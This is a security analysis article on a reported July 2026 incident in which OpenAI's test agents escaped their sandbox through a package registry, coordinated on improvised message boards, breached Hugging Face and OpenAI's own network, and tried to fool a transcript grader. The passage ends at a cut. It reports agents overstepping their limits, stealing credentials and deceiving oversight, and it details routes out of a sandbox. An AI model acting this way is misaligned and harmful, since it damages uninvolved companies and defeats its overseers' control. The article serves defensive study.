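# Enterprise security lessons drawn from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach

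## The July 2026 breach and OpenAI's report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not instructed them to do this, and it took a week to discover that the intruders were its own agents. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Over the following months, security companies, consultants and journalists told other businesses what to learn from it. Whether their advice is sound depends on what failed and on how much of OpenAI's account others have been able to check.

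An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Companies usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet. Because programs often need other software, OpenAI let its sandboxes reach a package registry, an internal store from which programs fetch approved software. The registry ran on Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about when someone first exploits it.

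### The ExploitGym test

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face had started out on a test called ExploitGym. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, describe what it measures, which is the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent receives the source code of a real program, a description of a flaw in it and an input that triggers the flaw. From there it has to get its own code running on the target machine with rights it should not have. To prove that it succeeded, it must hand in a "flag", a secret value stored where no legitimate user can read it. In the published version a second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt, to see whether the attack really used the given flaw or took a shortcut. (OpenAI describes ExploitGym as a test of discovering flaws as well as exploiting them. That is a little off, since the designers supply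 the flaw.)

The test has 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers and 193 from the Linux kernel. When Wang and colleagues published it in May 2026, the best system they tried solved 157 tasks within a two-hour limit.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests like this to learn the most damage the model could do and which safeguards it will need. Filters that block dangerous requests would hide what the model can do, so OpenAI ran the test without the ones it uses on the models it sells. Wang and colleagues disabled safeguards in their main experiments for the same reason. Testing without filters makes sense as measurement, but it meant OpenAI had to rely mostly on the sandbox and its network controls to contain the model.

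Some of the tasks have no solution. According to METR's outside review of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) for which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. This figure may be lower because OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, not how the agent got it. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

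### From a note in May to the breach in July

The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It kept trying for a long time and attacked the package registry to try to reach the internet through it. The attack failed, but the agent happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent that needed a protein database file deliberately left a note in the registry asking any other agent to upload it. By May 13, agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They didn't need to hack anything to create what OpenAI calls a message board, because they all had the same registry credential and could use it to write files.

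On May 26, agents got onto the internet by making the registry, which had its own connection, send requests for them. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about that time, but the people who later led the security response did not hear about it.

A month later, on June 26, agents exploited a zero-day in the registry to make themselves administrators. They created accounts and, over the following week, gained the ability to run commands on it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff let the test continue. By late July 4, the agents were using the registry so heavily that it stopped working. Staff who came to restore it on July 5 found the unauthorized administrator account, took the registry offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt registry running early on July 6, and the rebuild also wiped the message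 board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

The repair held for two days. Just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt registry, then exploited another zero-day in it. Later that day they found a new way to leave notes, by writing messages in the names of folders they created. METR's reviewers traced the busiest of these new message boards to one agent, which had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there.

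OpenAI's technical report describes what followed as a familiar kind of cheating, in which the agents looked for the solutions online. METR's reviewers, who read the agents' messages and reasoning, came to a somewhat different view. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the second check, in which a grader goes through the transcripts to see how an agent got the flag, and they spent days on ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly because files there might show how the grader worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, comes close to the reviewers' version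 and concedes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Hugging Face had no part in the test. The agents targeted it because they inferred that it might have useful files, which is uncomfortable for other companies.

On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open without a login, and used it as a base for later steps. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers expose some of its secrets, including live credentials. Shortly after 16:00 on July 11, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. That night and the next day, they spread to several groups of machines and collected more credentials. By the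 time Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, they had copied private data and source code.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model and said its own AI-assisted monitoring had caught it. It had closed the routes the attacker used, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. When staff gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that they could run on their own machines. Based on this experience, Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet such a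 model and have it ready before an incident.

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Meanwhile, its agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own research network. A security alert on July 19 led staff to that activity, and they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

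### How large it was

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the live server processes that handle uploaded datasets. They gained root access (full control) on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but nobody merged it and it never reached a live system. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI says that none of its own customers' data was affected.

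The speed of the attack is what security teams have most reason to remember. In under 13 hours, from Saturday afternoon to early Sunday morning, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines that run as one system). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

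The agents got further inside OpenAI than the public story about Hugging Face might suggest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites the technical report as saying that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. This happened on July 19, after the Hugging Face intrusion was over, and OpenAI treats it as a separate chain of events.

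METR's reviewers found that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 took part in the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but without its usual safeguards. One of these GPT-5.6 agents reproduced the attack and ran code on a Hugging Face worker.

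Some agents declined to take part, and OpenAI's blog post quotes the reasoning of several that read the board, called the activity unethical and left it alone. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in.

### What the reports cover and what they leave out

In the first weeks, Hugging Face disclosed more about the breach than OpenAI, the company responsible. Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account at the end of July, when OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI gave a fuller timeline in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. It published its 37-page technical report on August 26, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published their 91-page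 review.

The outside review had a narrow scope. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material they saw dates from July 7 or later. This leaves out the message boards of May and June and the attack on OpenAI's own network. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three, lists other questions the agreement excluded: how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check it.

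The reviewers took no payment apart from roughly $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models during the work. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the reviewers write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their text notes it.

The reviewers also discuss the limits of their method at length. The evidence ran to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Nobody could read that in six days, so the reviewers handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore no more than good estimates.

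The review is strong evidence of what the agents did and why, but it provides almost no evidence about which controls failed inside OpenAI or whether the new ones will hold. On those points, the public has only OpenAI's word. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an adviser on OpenAI's own response. The account of what happened at Hugging Face is better supported, because Hugging Face published its own reconstruction a month before OpenAI's report. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it matched the agent's logs, found on a code sandbox the agent had used, with logs from its own platform.

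Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the technical report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and the messages OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI's blog post from the same day quotes a number of messages. METR's reviewers, also writing that day, report that the instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that it would fail otherwise, but the exact wording is still missing. A larger gap for a company that wants to learn from the case is how OpenAI's staff handled the early warnings. OpenAI admits that these signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handled them, but it does not explain why the sighting in late May went no further.

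The report covers one incident, and there were others. In early September, Fortune (2026) described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had targeted a German wiki, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any company lawyers had done so, which is narrower than the accusation about executives. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company said that the AI field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and promised a framework of its own. OpenAI later set up a page on other incidents. The August report is best read as a detailed account of the worst known case, and it does not show how often agents behave this way.

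### Who drew lessons from it

In late July, a month before OpenAI's report, Elastic, which sells intrusion-detection software, matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Elastic claimed that the rules already covered these types of behaviour. That is plausible, since using stolen credentials and moving from machine to machine are old techniques, but matching rules to an attack on paper afterwards is weaker evidence than testing them against the real attack.

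On September 1, Kahn (2026), the AI editor of Fortune, took the August reports as a reason for all companies to rethink how they secure AI agents. By then, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state officials had asked it to preserve documents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raised the possibility that Europe's incident-reporting rules do not cover an unreleased model like the one that carried out most of the breach.

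Through the autumn the advice became more general and further removed from the technical record. Arctic Wolf, which sells a security monitoring service, used the incident to argue for human oversight. Consultants and industry analysts addressed executives whose companies were starting to use their own agents, and consumer publications told ordinary users which permissions to give an AI assistant.

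## What OpenAI told other organisations to change

"Lessons for Security", a two-page chapter of OpenAI's technical report, is for companies that may never test an AI model. OpenAI tells them to stop planning for attackers who need a human operator, and to expect criminals to use groups of AI agents. It also tells them to protect each important asset with several controls that fail independently, and to have their own AI agents attack those controls continually. The defensive advice depends on OpenAI's beliefs about attackers, so those beliefs need checking first.

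### What OpenAI expects attackers to do

OpenAI wants companies to stop assuming that intruders sleep, follow only a few leads at once and usually finish one step before starting the next. Security teams have long relied on these human limits, but agents keep working, share what they find and combine weaknesses that look minor when assessed separately. In July, one agent took a Hugging Face credential that another had posted and got a public website-screenshot service to fetch data with it. The agent then read another set of credentials from the resulting image. Someone reviewing the screenshot service on its own would probably not have listed it as a way into Hugging Face.

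The breach is good evidence that an attack can run without continuous human direction, since the people responsible did not know it was happening. It is weaker evidence about what criminals can do, because OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and let some of them reason for far longer than its commercial products allow, which few gangs could afford. OpenAI still predicts that attackers "will refine and distill offensive agent collectives", and says companies should expect attacks more sophisticated than July's in the near term. The chapter contains no data to support this forecast.

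By November, some data was available. The group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave AI agents stolen credentials and let them work their way through victims' networks, as Markovic reported in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026). Two weeks later, Google's threat researchers described what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. OpenAI's agents had done much the same by accident four months earlier. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. These figures don't give a reliable success rate, because victims are more likely to notice an attack that works.

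OpenAI was therefore right that attackers would automate more of their work. This trend had already begun by early June, when EM360Tech, a technology media company, cited reports from Google and Anthropic of attacks that were 80 to 90% autonomous. So far, there is less evidence for OpenAI's prediction that attacks would become more sophisticated. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the tools in Google's case gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked several campaigns for the security company Palo Alto Networks and found that agents used standard tools and also left distinctive traces. A company that monitors its systems has a fair chance of detecting attacks like these, though someone still has to act in time to stop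 them.

### Why controls have to fail separately

OpenAI's main defensive advice is for companies to back each security goal with "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation. Controls are independent when they share no weakness, so that one failure does not defeat them all.

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose a company has three controls between an agent and its customer data, and each fails one time in ten. If the controls are independent, all three fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Now suppose they also rely on the same login system, and a flaw in it defeats all three 5% of the time. The joint failure rate becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1%, which is roughly 50 times higher. A fourth control that relied on the same login system would lower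 the rate only to about 5.0%.

OpenAI's package registry was a shared weakness of this kind. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The outbound network controls acted as a second barrier and blocked the attempt, but the agent then bypassed them through the registry's own connection. OpenAI has since begun putting two separate layers of network isolation around its riskiest workloads.

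Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 offers less comfort when there are many attackers. If 700 agents each make one independent attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. (That is about the number that attacked Hugging Face, although each made far more than one attempt.)

This calculation assumes that every attempt starts from scratch, which is wrong for agents that share discoveries. In the example, an agent working alone must beat all three independent controls in a single attempt, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. But if an agent that beats one control can post the method or the stolen credential, the next agent can start from there, and the group needs about ten attempts per control, or 30 in all. With 700 agents, success is close to certain.

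The July agents worked much more like this second group. METR's reviewers found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that might ruin their own task but would inform the others. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that the reviewers sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, which helps defenders, but the coordinating agent removed that advantage when it noticed "too many duplicate efforts" and divided up the work.

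OpenAI's timeline suggests that a group of agents can get around independent controls in stages, although OpenAI writes that they must get around all of them "simultaneously". On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the registry's storage, and used it to regain the administrator access that the first group had lost. Having several controls gives defenders time, but unless they use it to revoke credentials and rebuild machines, the next agent will start where the last one stopped.

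### Continual testing by AI agents

A company's defences also weaken over time, as staff forget to close a connection they opened for one project, or several individually harmless changes combine to create a gap. OpenAI therefore advises companies to run their own "red team" of AI agents, which attack the company with its permission, to check continually that its most important security rules still hold. One such rule might be that no test machine can reach the internet.

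The July registry repair is a decent argument for this. Around midday on July 6, hours after the rebuilt version went live, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so a single check that afternoon could easily have missed the problem. Agents got through about 35 hours later. A tester that kept trying might have found the hole first, although nobody has shown this.

OpenAI called more autonomous and continuous testing vital for other organisations, but in August it was still working towards this itself. It was still using its existing security and red-team processes for the initial assessments.

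A more awkward problem is that an agent able to find a way through a company's defences is the kind that escaped from OpenAI. In a July post about the breach (*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*), the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer-run security monitoring service, listed automated red teams among the systems that companies should isolate, with no path to live credentials or the open internet. An agent under those restrictions cannot fully test a live system. A company could let it attack a copy instead, but the copy may lack the accidental gaps that testing is meant to find. OpenAI's chapter does not address this problem.

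ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, adds that regulators may want a record of why an autonomous system did something, and many models cannot supply one that a nontechnical reader can follow. It also says that organisations tend to underestimate how much they must tidy their data and procedures before such a system is useful. For a small company, a scheduled script that tries to open forbidden connections would be a safer start. It will catch connections that someone forgot to close, though it will miss more inventive routes.

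### New threat or old negligence

OpenAI says the agents' abilities represent "a critical shift in the security landscape". Many outside experts thought the company had failed to contain something dangerous. In *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, Cluley (2026) wrote for the security company Bitdefender that the fault was not the AI's and that OpenAI had not properly isolated its test system. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Brangham and Norris in a PBS NewsHour interview on August 31 that OpenAI had neglected basic sandboxing and that its monitoring fell below industry standards.

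The criticism of OpenAI's monitoring is well founded. Marcus read out a passage in which an agent called its own attack "arguably unauthorized", and asked why no system had been looking for such statements. OpenAI has in effect conceded this by saying that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Scientific American (*The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*) that he was surprised OpenAI had only now begun to assess an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step separately. He thinks assessing the whole sequence should be standard.

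OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox. The agents had no direct internet access and needed previously unknown flaws to get out, so some critics went too far, including a researcher quoted by Cluley who complained that OpenAI used a machine "with a live network connection". Cluley argues, more fairly, that a restricted connection was not enough and that a test of attack skills should have no route to the internet at all. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, made a similar point to Scientific American, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

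The case for a new threat is stronger when it comes to why the attack worked on Hugging Face, which negligence at OpenAI does not explain. Agents found unknown flaws, coordinated in the hundreds and spread through Hugging Face's clusters overnight. Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats, places the incident at the highest level of its scale for AI autonomy. But Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also points out that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions were part of approaches that failed. A human team that failed so often would run out of time, but agents could make enough attempts to get the few successes they needed.

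The SANS post played down the threat partly because the best models solved only about 10 to 20% of tasks on tests such as ExploitGym. That figure was already out of date, because OpenAI's models had together produced a correct answer at least once for 78% of ExploitGym's tasks, though they may sometimes have used a shortcut.

OpenAI overstates how strong the defences were. It says that the agents beat "hardened production environments", yet Hugging Face's software ran instructions hidden in an uploaded dataset. After the breach, Hugging Face tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. These sensible repairs suggest that the environments could have been hardened further. Some ordinary controls did work. When a GPT-5.6 agent tried to use one machine's credentials to read secrets across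 the cluster, Hugging Face's permissions blocked the attempt.

OpenAI is mostly describing what an attacker can now do, while its critics are describing what OpenAI should have done, so both can be right, and they agree about methods. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had invented no wholly new way of hacking, and Arctic Wolf takes the same view. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules" and that least privilege (giving each person or program only the access its task needs), isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. But attackers are now quicker to find where a company has neglected these measures.

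Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and was also an experiment that escaped. Although the worm was a new kind of event, its author was still responsible for releasing it.

### "Assume Autonomy" and the sale of AI defences

Security companies quickly took up the threat claim. In July, CX Today's *Security Industry Warns OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Marks Beginning of the ‘Auto-Hacking’ Era* quoted Mary Ann Miller, an executive at the identity-checking company Prove, who said that humans alone would be too slow to stop AI attacks and that AI would have to stop them in real time.

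The best-known slogan is "Assume Autonomy", which updates "assume breach", the older rule that companies should plan as if an intruder were already inside. In October, *Assume Autonomy* (Ferguson, 2026) urged security leaders to rethink visibility, authority, oversight and recovery before decisions made at machine speed escape human control. Ferguson, vice president of security intelligence at the security company Forescout, was already promoting the idea at a trade event in early June, a month before the breach gave it a vivid example.

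An earlier article under the same slogan, Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, spells out what it means in practice. Companies should let a defensive system act on its own only under four conditions:

- It has enough context to know what each machine does and what depends on it.
- Its powers start narrow and grow as it earns confidence.
- Staff can quickly reverse what it does.
- Staff can see why it acted.

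The article warns that a company that automates its defence without a clear picture of its own systems gets "automated guesswork". It adds that an analyst who approves decisions without understanding them provides no real oversight.

This is good advice, and more cautious than the slogan. Narrow powers and quick reversal make sense for any program that can shut down a server by mistake. The emphasis on visibility needs more scrutiny, particularly the claim that unmanaged devices, industrial equipment and remote machines are the least understood parts of a network. Forescout sells a tool for this, which Security MEA's *Forescout Introduces VistaroAI for Proactive Cybersecurity* describes as an AI product that reports new devices and changing risks, then recommends actions for staff to approve. At OpenAI, staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue. Unknown devices were not what failed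 there, though they may well be a serious problem for hospitals and factories.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its chapter's call for "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes", because it sells such products. In March, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) reported that Codex Security, an OpenAI agent that finds and fixes software flaws, could take business from older security companies. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced an expansion of these products on June 22, less than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The SANS post warned in July that disclosures of this kind also advertise what a model can do, and advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it. METR's reviewers have since corroborated the account of the agents' behaviour, but they did not examine whether other companies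 should buy AI defences.

The market is already large. theCUBE Research, an industry analyst firm, reported in September that Palo Alto Networks' product for protecting AI systems had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within four quarters. Vendors do not always have an incentive to call the threat new. Elastic was promoting its existing rules, so it suited the company to call the attack path familiar. Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, made a similar argument for Vectra, which also sells detection software.

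The best evidence for AI defence comes from Hugging Face, whose main business is not selling security products. It does host downloadable models, however, so its advice to keep one ready suits its business. Hugging Face says that a language model sorting through its security data helped to reveal the intrusion, and that AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours rather than the usual days. But the agents had been running commands on its systems for nearly two days by the time it shut them out. AI did not prevent the attack, and nothing in the incident shows that an automated response would have done so.

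A company deciding what to buy could reasonably use AI to sort alerts and read logs, and ask for proof before letting it act alone. Gartner's *Defending Against Rogue AI* (2026), a webinar for security leaders, described strong fundamentals as the best preparation for future attacks. Gartner sells advice and has less financial stake in any one product.

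## Network isolation and shared services

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could connect to a package registry that did, and the agents got out through it. Other companies can easily end up with the same arrangement if they block an AI agent's internet access but let it use internal services that go online on its behalf.

### How an approved service became a way out

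Each test or training run had its own container, an isolated space for running software that shares its host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent might have a command line, a browser and a way to install software inside the container. OpenAI controlled the container's network connections separately, with rules that varied by task.

Agents that write or test programs need software packages, most of which come from public sites. OpenAI had its agents request packages through the registry, which fetched them from those sites. This common practice lets a company restrict downloads in one place and continue working when a public site is down. But the registry has to accept requests from machines the company doesn't trust while staying connected to the internet, so anyone who can choose what it fetches effectively has internet access too.

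The agents did this through server-side request forgery, a well-known type of flaw that lets someone make a server send requests to addresses it should not contact. The flaw can also give access to a server's own internal interfaces. On June 12, agents got the registry to send a request to one of its internal interfaces and return the response.

Agents also got around the network restrictions through a second approved service, a web cache that fetched internet content under central controls for some workloads. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research run used it to reach Hugging Face, where users can host small applications. With user credentials they had found exposed online, they set up an application that relayed requests to other sites, then ran a Google search through it. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July breach, but it shows that approving a site where users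 can run their own programs can amount to approving the whole internet.

The security company Rapid7 had identified the general problem by July 23, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. Its *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) argues that package mirrors (registries that keep copies of public software), build systems and similar services become part of the security boundary once they sit between a capable agent and the internet. A company should therefore protect them as carefully as its firewall.

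### Why the July repair did not hold

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI staff removed the shared registry credential from new research workloads, blocked the parts of the registry that agents were known to have exploited, and restricted the types of request that agents could send it. All three fixes addressed things the agents had already done. Agents could still reach the registry, which kept its own internet connection.

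Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached a public bug-tracking page through the rebuilt registry. Removing the credential also did not stop agents from setting up a new message board, because they could create folders in the registry without logging in, according to OpenAI's blog post. On July 9, they also obtained access tokens from the registry without logging in, and those tokens were valid for a year.

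The repair kept agents from regaining administrator rights for a week, despite further attempts. They regained them on July 13 by exploiting a flaw in how the registry processed one type of package. OpenAI had kept the agents off the internet for only two days, however.

A firewall outside the registry might have done better if it had let the registry contact only the sites that supply packages. It would probably have blocked access to the bug-tracking page, whichever flaw the agents used. The agents could still have looked for a package site that would relay their requests, but they would have had far fewer options.

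OpenAI's staff also misjudged what they were repairing. SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026), an account of OpenAI's Black Hat talk, reports that the company discovered the message board in early July and immediately shut it down. But according to the later technical report, the leaders of the response were treating the case as a compromised server and did not know that the board existed when their rebuild wiped it. The research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier board and internet route were open, and rebuilding a server could not undo anything the model had learned from them.

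### JFrog's case for faster patching

JFrog, which makes the registry software, drew a different lesson from the same events. Its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents speed of repair as the leading factor in security. JFrog had fixed the flaws for its cloud customers and told customers who run their own copy, as OpenAI did, to upgrade. It also claimed that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event".

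It is unclear which event JFrog means. If it means the discovery on July 5, the system was patched only against known flaws, and agents were exploiting others by July 8. Sources also disagree on how many flaws the agents found. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports that JFrog credited OpenAI's models with nine, while Willison (2026) counted eight in the release notes.

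JFrog's customer advisories also show the limits of patching. JFrog issued 43 for the registry in under five weeks (13 on July 27; 25 on August 12; four on August 25; and one on August 28), after only two in the previous two years. It does not attribute all of these to OpenAI's models. At least six describe ways to make the registry send requests to unintended addresses, most of them in the code for different package formats. A registry that handles many formats has many separate pieces of code that fetch outside content, so closing one route leaves the others open.

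The August 28 flaw was the only one of the 43 that JFrog rated critical. Under default settings, it could let someone with no login become an administrator. It affected the version that JFrog had recommended three days earlier, so customers who had promptly installed that version had to upgrade again.

Fast patching is still worthwhile. On July 19, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to break out of the registry's container onto its host machine, and prompt patching might have stopped that step. But patching can't stop a zero-day, and the agents' main routes out of OpenAI relied on zero-days. JFrog also has a reason to stress speed, since it sells a cloud service that it says it patches immediately. JFrog's advice to assume that "any accessible resource will be found and used" is more useful.

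### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI cut off all outbound access from its research sandboxes, then began restoring it under new rules. The August technical report describes the permanent design, parts of which OpenAI was still building.

OpenAI is limiting outbound access to a short list of approved destinations, which removes the registry's ability to contact arbitrary addresses. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, even indirectly, and may use only a cached service, and only when a specific workflow needs it. An agent can't look up a new software library unless someone has arranged access, and someone has to maintain the list of approved destinations. The cache also needs monitoring, given what agents did with a similar service in May.

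High-risk code must now run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that breaks that kernel is still inside the simulated computer, whereas an agent that breaks the kernel from a container could reach the real computer. The July tests already had some of this protection, since the machines that agents took over around their sandboxes on July 9 were virtual, but the route through the registry was still open. The kernel escape of July 19 started from the registry's container, so a rule that covered only the agents' own code would not have prevented it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the requirement to software that could be compromised while processing model output, which should include services like the registry. Virtual machines generally need more memory than containers and start more slowly,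 and that adds up across tens of thousands of agents.

One layer of network control sits at the sandbox and the other in the wider cluster of machines. If an agent takes over its sandbox and disables the rules there, the cluster's rules should still apply. The outer layer would not have closed the July route unless it also restricted the registry's traffic. Staff now have to keep two sets of rules consistent and, when a legitimate connection fails, work out which set blocked it.

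OpenAI also wants to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. On July 19, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public entry points into OpenAI's cloud network, potentially exposing part of its internal test infrastructure to internet traffic. A firewall offers little protection if the program behind it can create a new way in. OpenAI has blocked the creation of such entry points from that environment, so researchers who have a good reason to need one will have to request it.

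OpenAI made its most drastic change to the supporting services. It removed the registry from this research environment, deleted the private links to the web cache, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services. This addresses the July escape more directly than any other change on the list, but staff lose the registry's convenience and must supply packages another way, probably by installing them before a run starts.

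OpenAI does not give the cost of each control, but says that securing its research environments as a whole brought "great cost and delays". It paused runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed workloads one at a time. A significant number were still paused on August 18. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly to improve monitoring. Few businesses could accept such an interruption, which is a good reason to map the connections before giving an agent access.

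### Tracing indirect connections in a company

Forrester, a technology advisory firm, tells security teams to map "transitive trust", meaning what an agent can reach through the services it is allowed to use. Suppose a company has a coding agent in a sandbox that has no internet access but can connect to three things.

| Direct connection | What that service can reach or affect | Routes that an audit of direct connections would miss |
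|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Public package sites; every machine that installs packages from the mirror | The agent makes the mirror contact other internet addresses, or stores an altered package that other machines install |
| Build server, which turns source code into working software | The internet; the code repository; the live servers that receive finished software | The agent submits code, and the build server runs it with its own connections and credentials |
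| Cloud account | The customer database; file storage; network settings | The agent opens a public entry point, or starts a new machine that has internet access |

The three internal services that can be reached directly have three separate routes to the internet and two to customer data or live servers. An audit of direct connections alone would miss these routes, and the company would pass because the audit would find only the three services and no internet access.

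Something similar to each of these happened in July. On July 9, an agent got OpenAI's registry to store the agent's own software under a trusted name, though OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran it. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code. Nobody merged it, but the agents still got the automated build system to run code that sent a signal over the network. A company that relies on staff to review code before merging it should check whether its build server runs the code before that review. The cloud route resembles the entry points that agents opened at OpenAI on July 19.

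Even if the company cuts the agent's connection to the build server, the agent can still affect that server through the mirror, because the build server installs packages from it. This route is easy to overlook because the build server starts the connection. The map therefore has to show both where each service can connect and which systems take software or data from it.

The company could close most of these routes with fairly ordinary measures:

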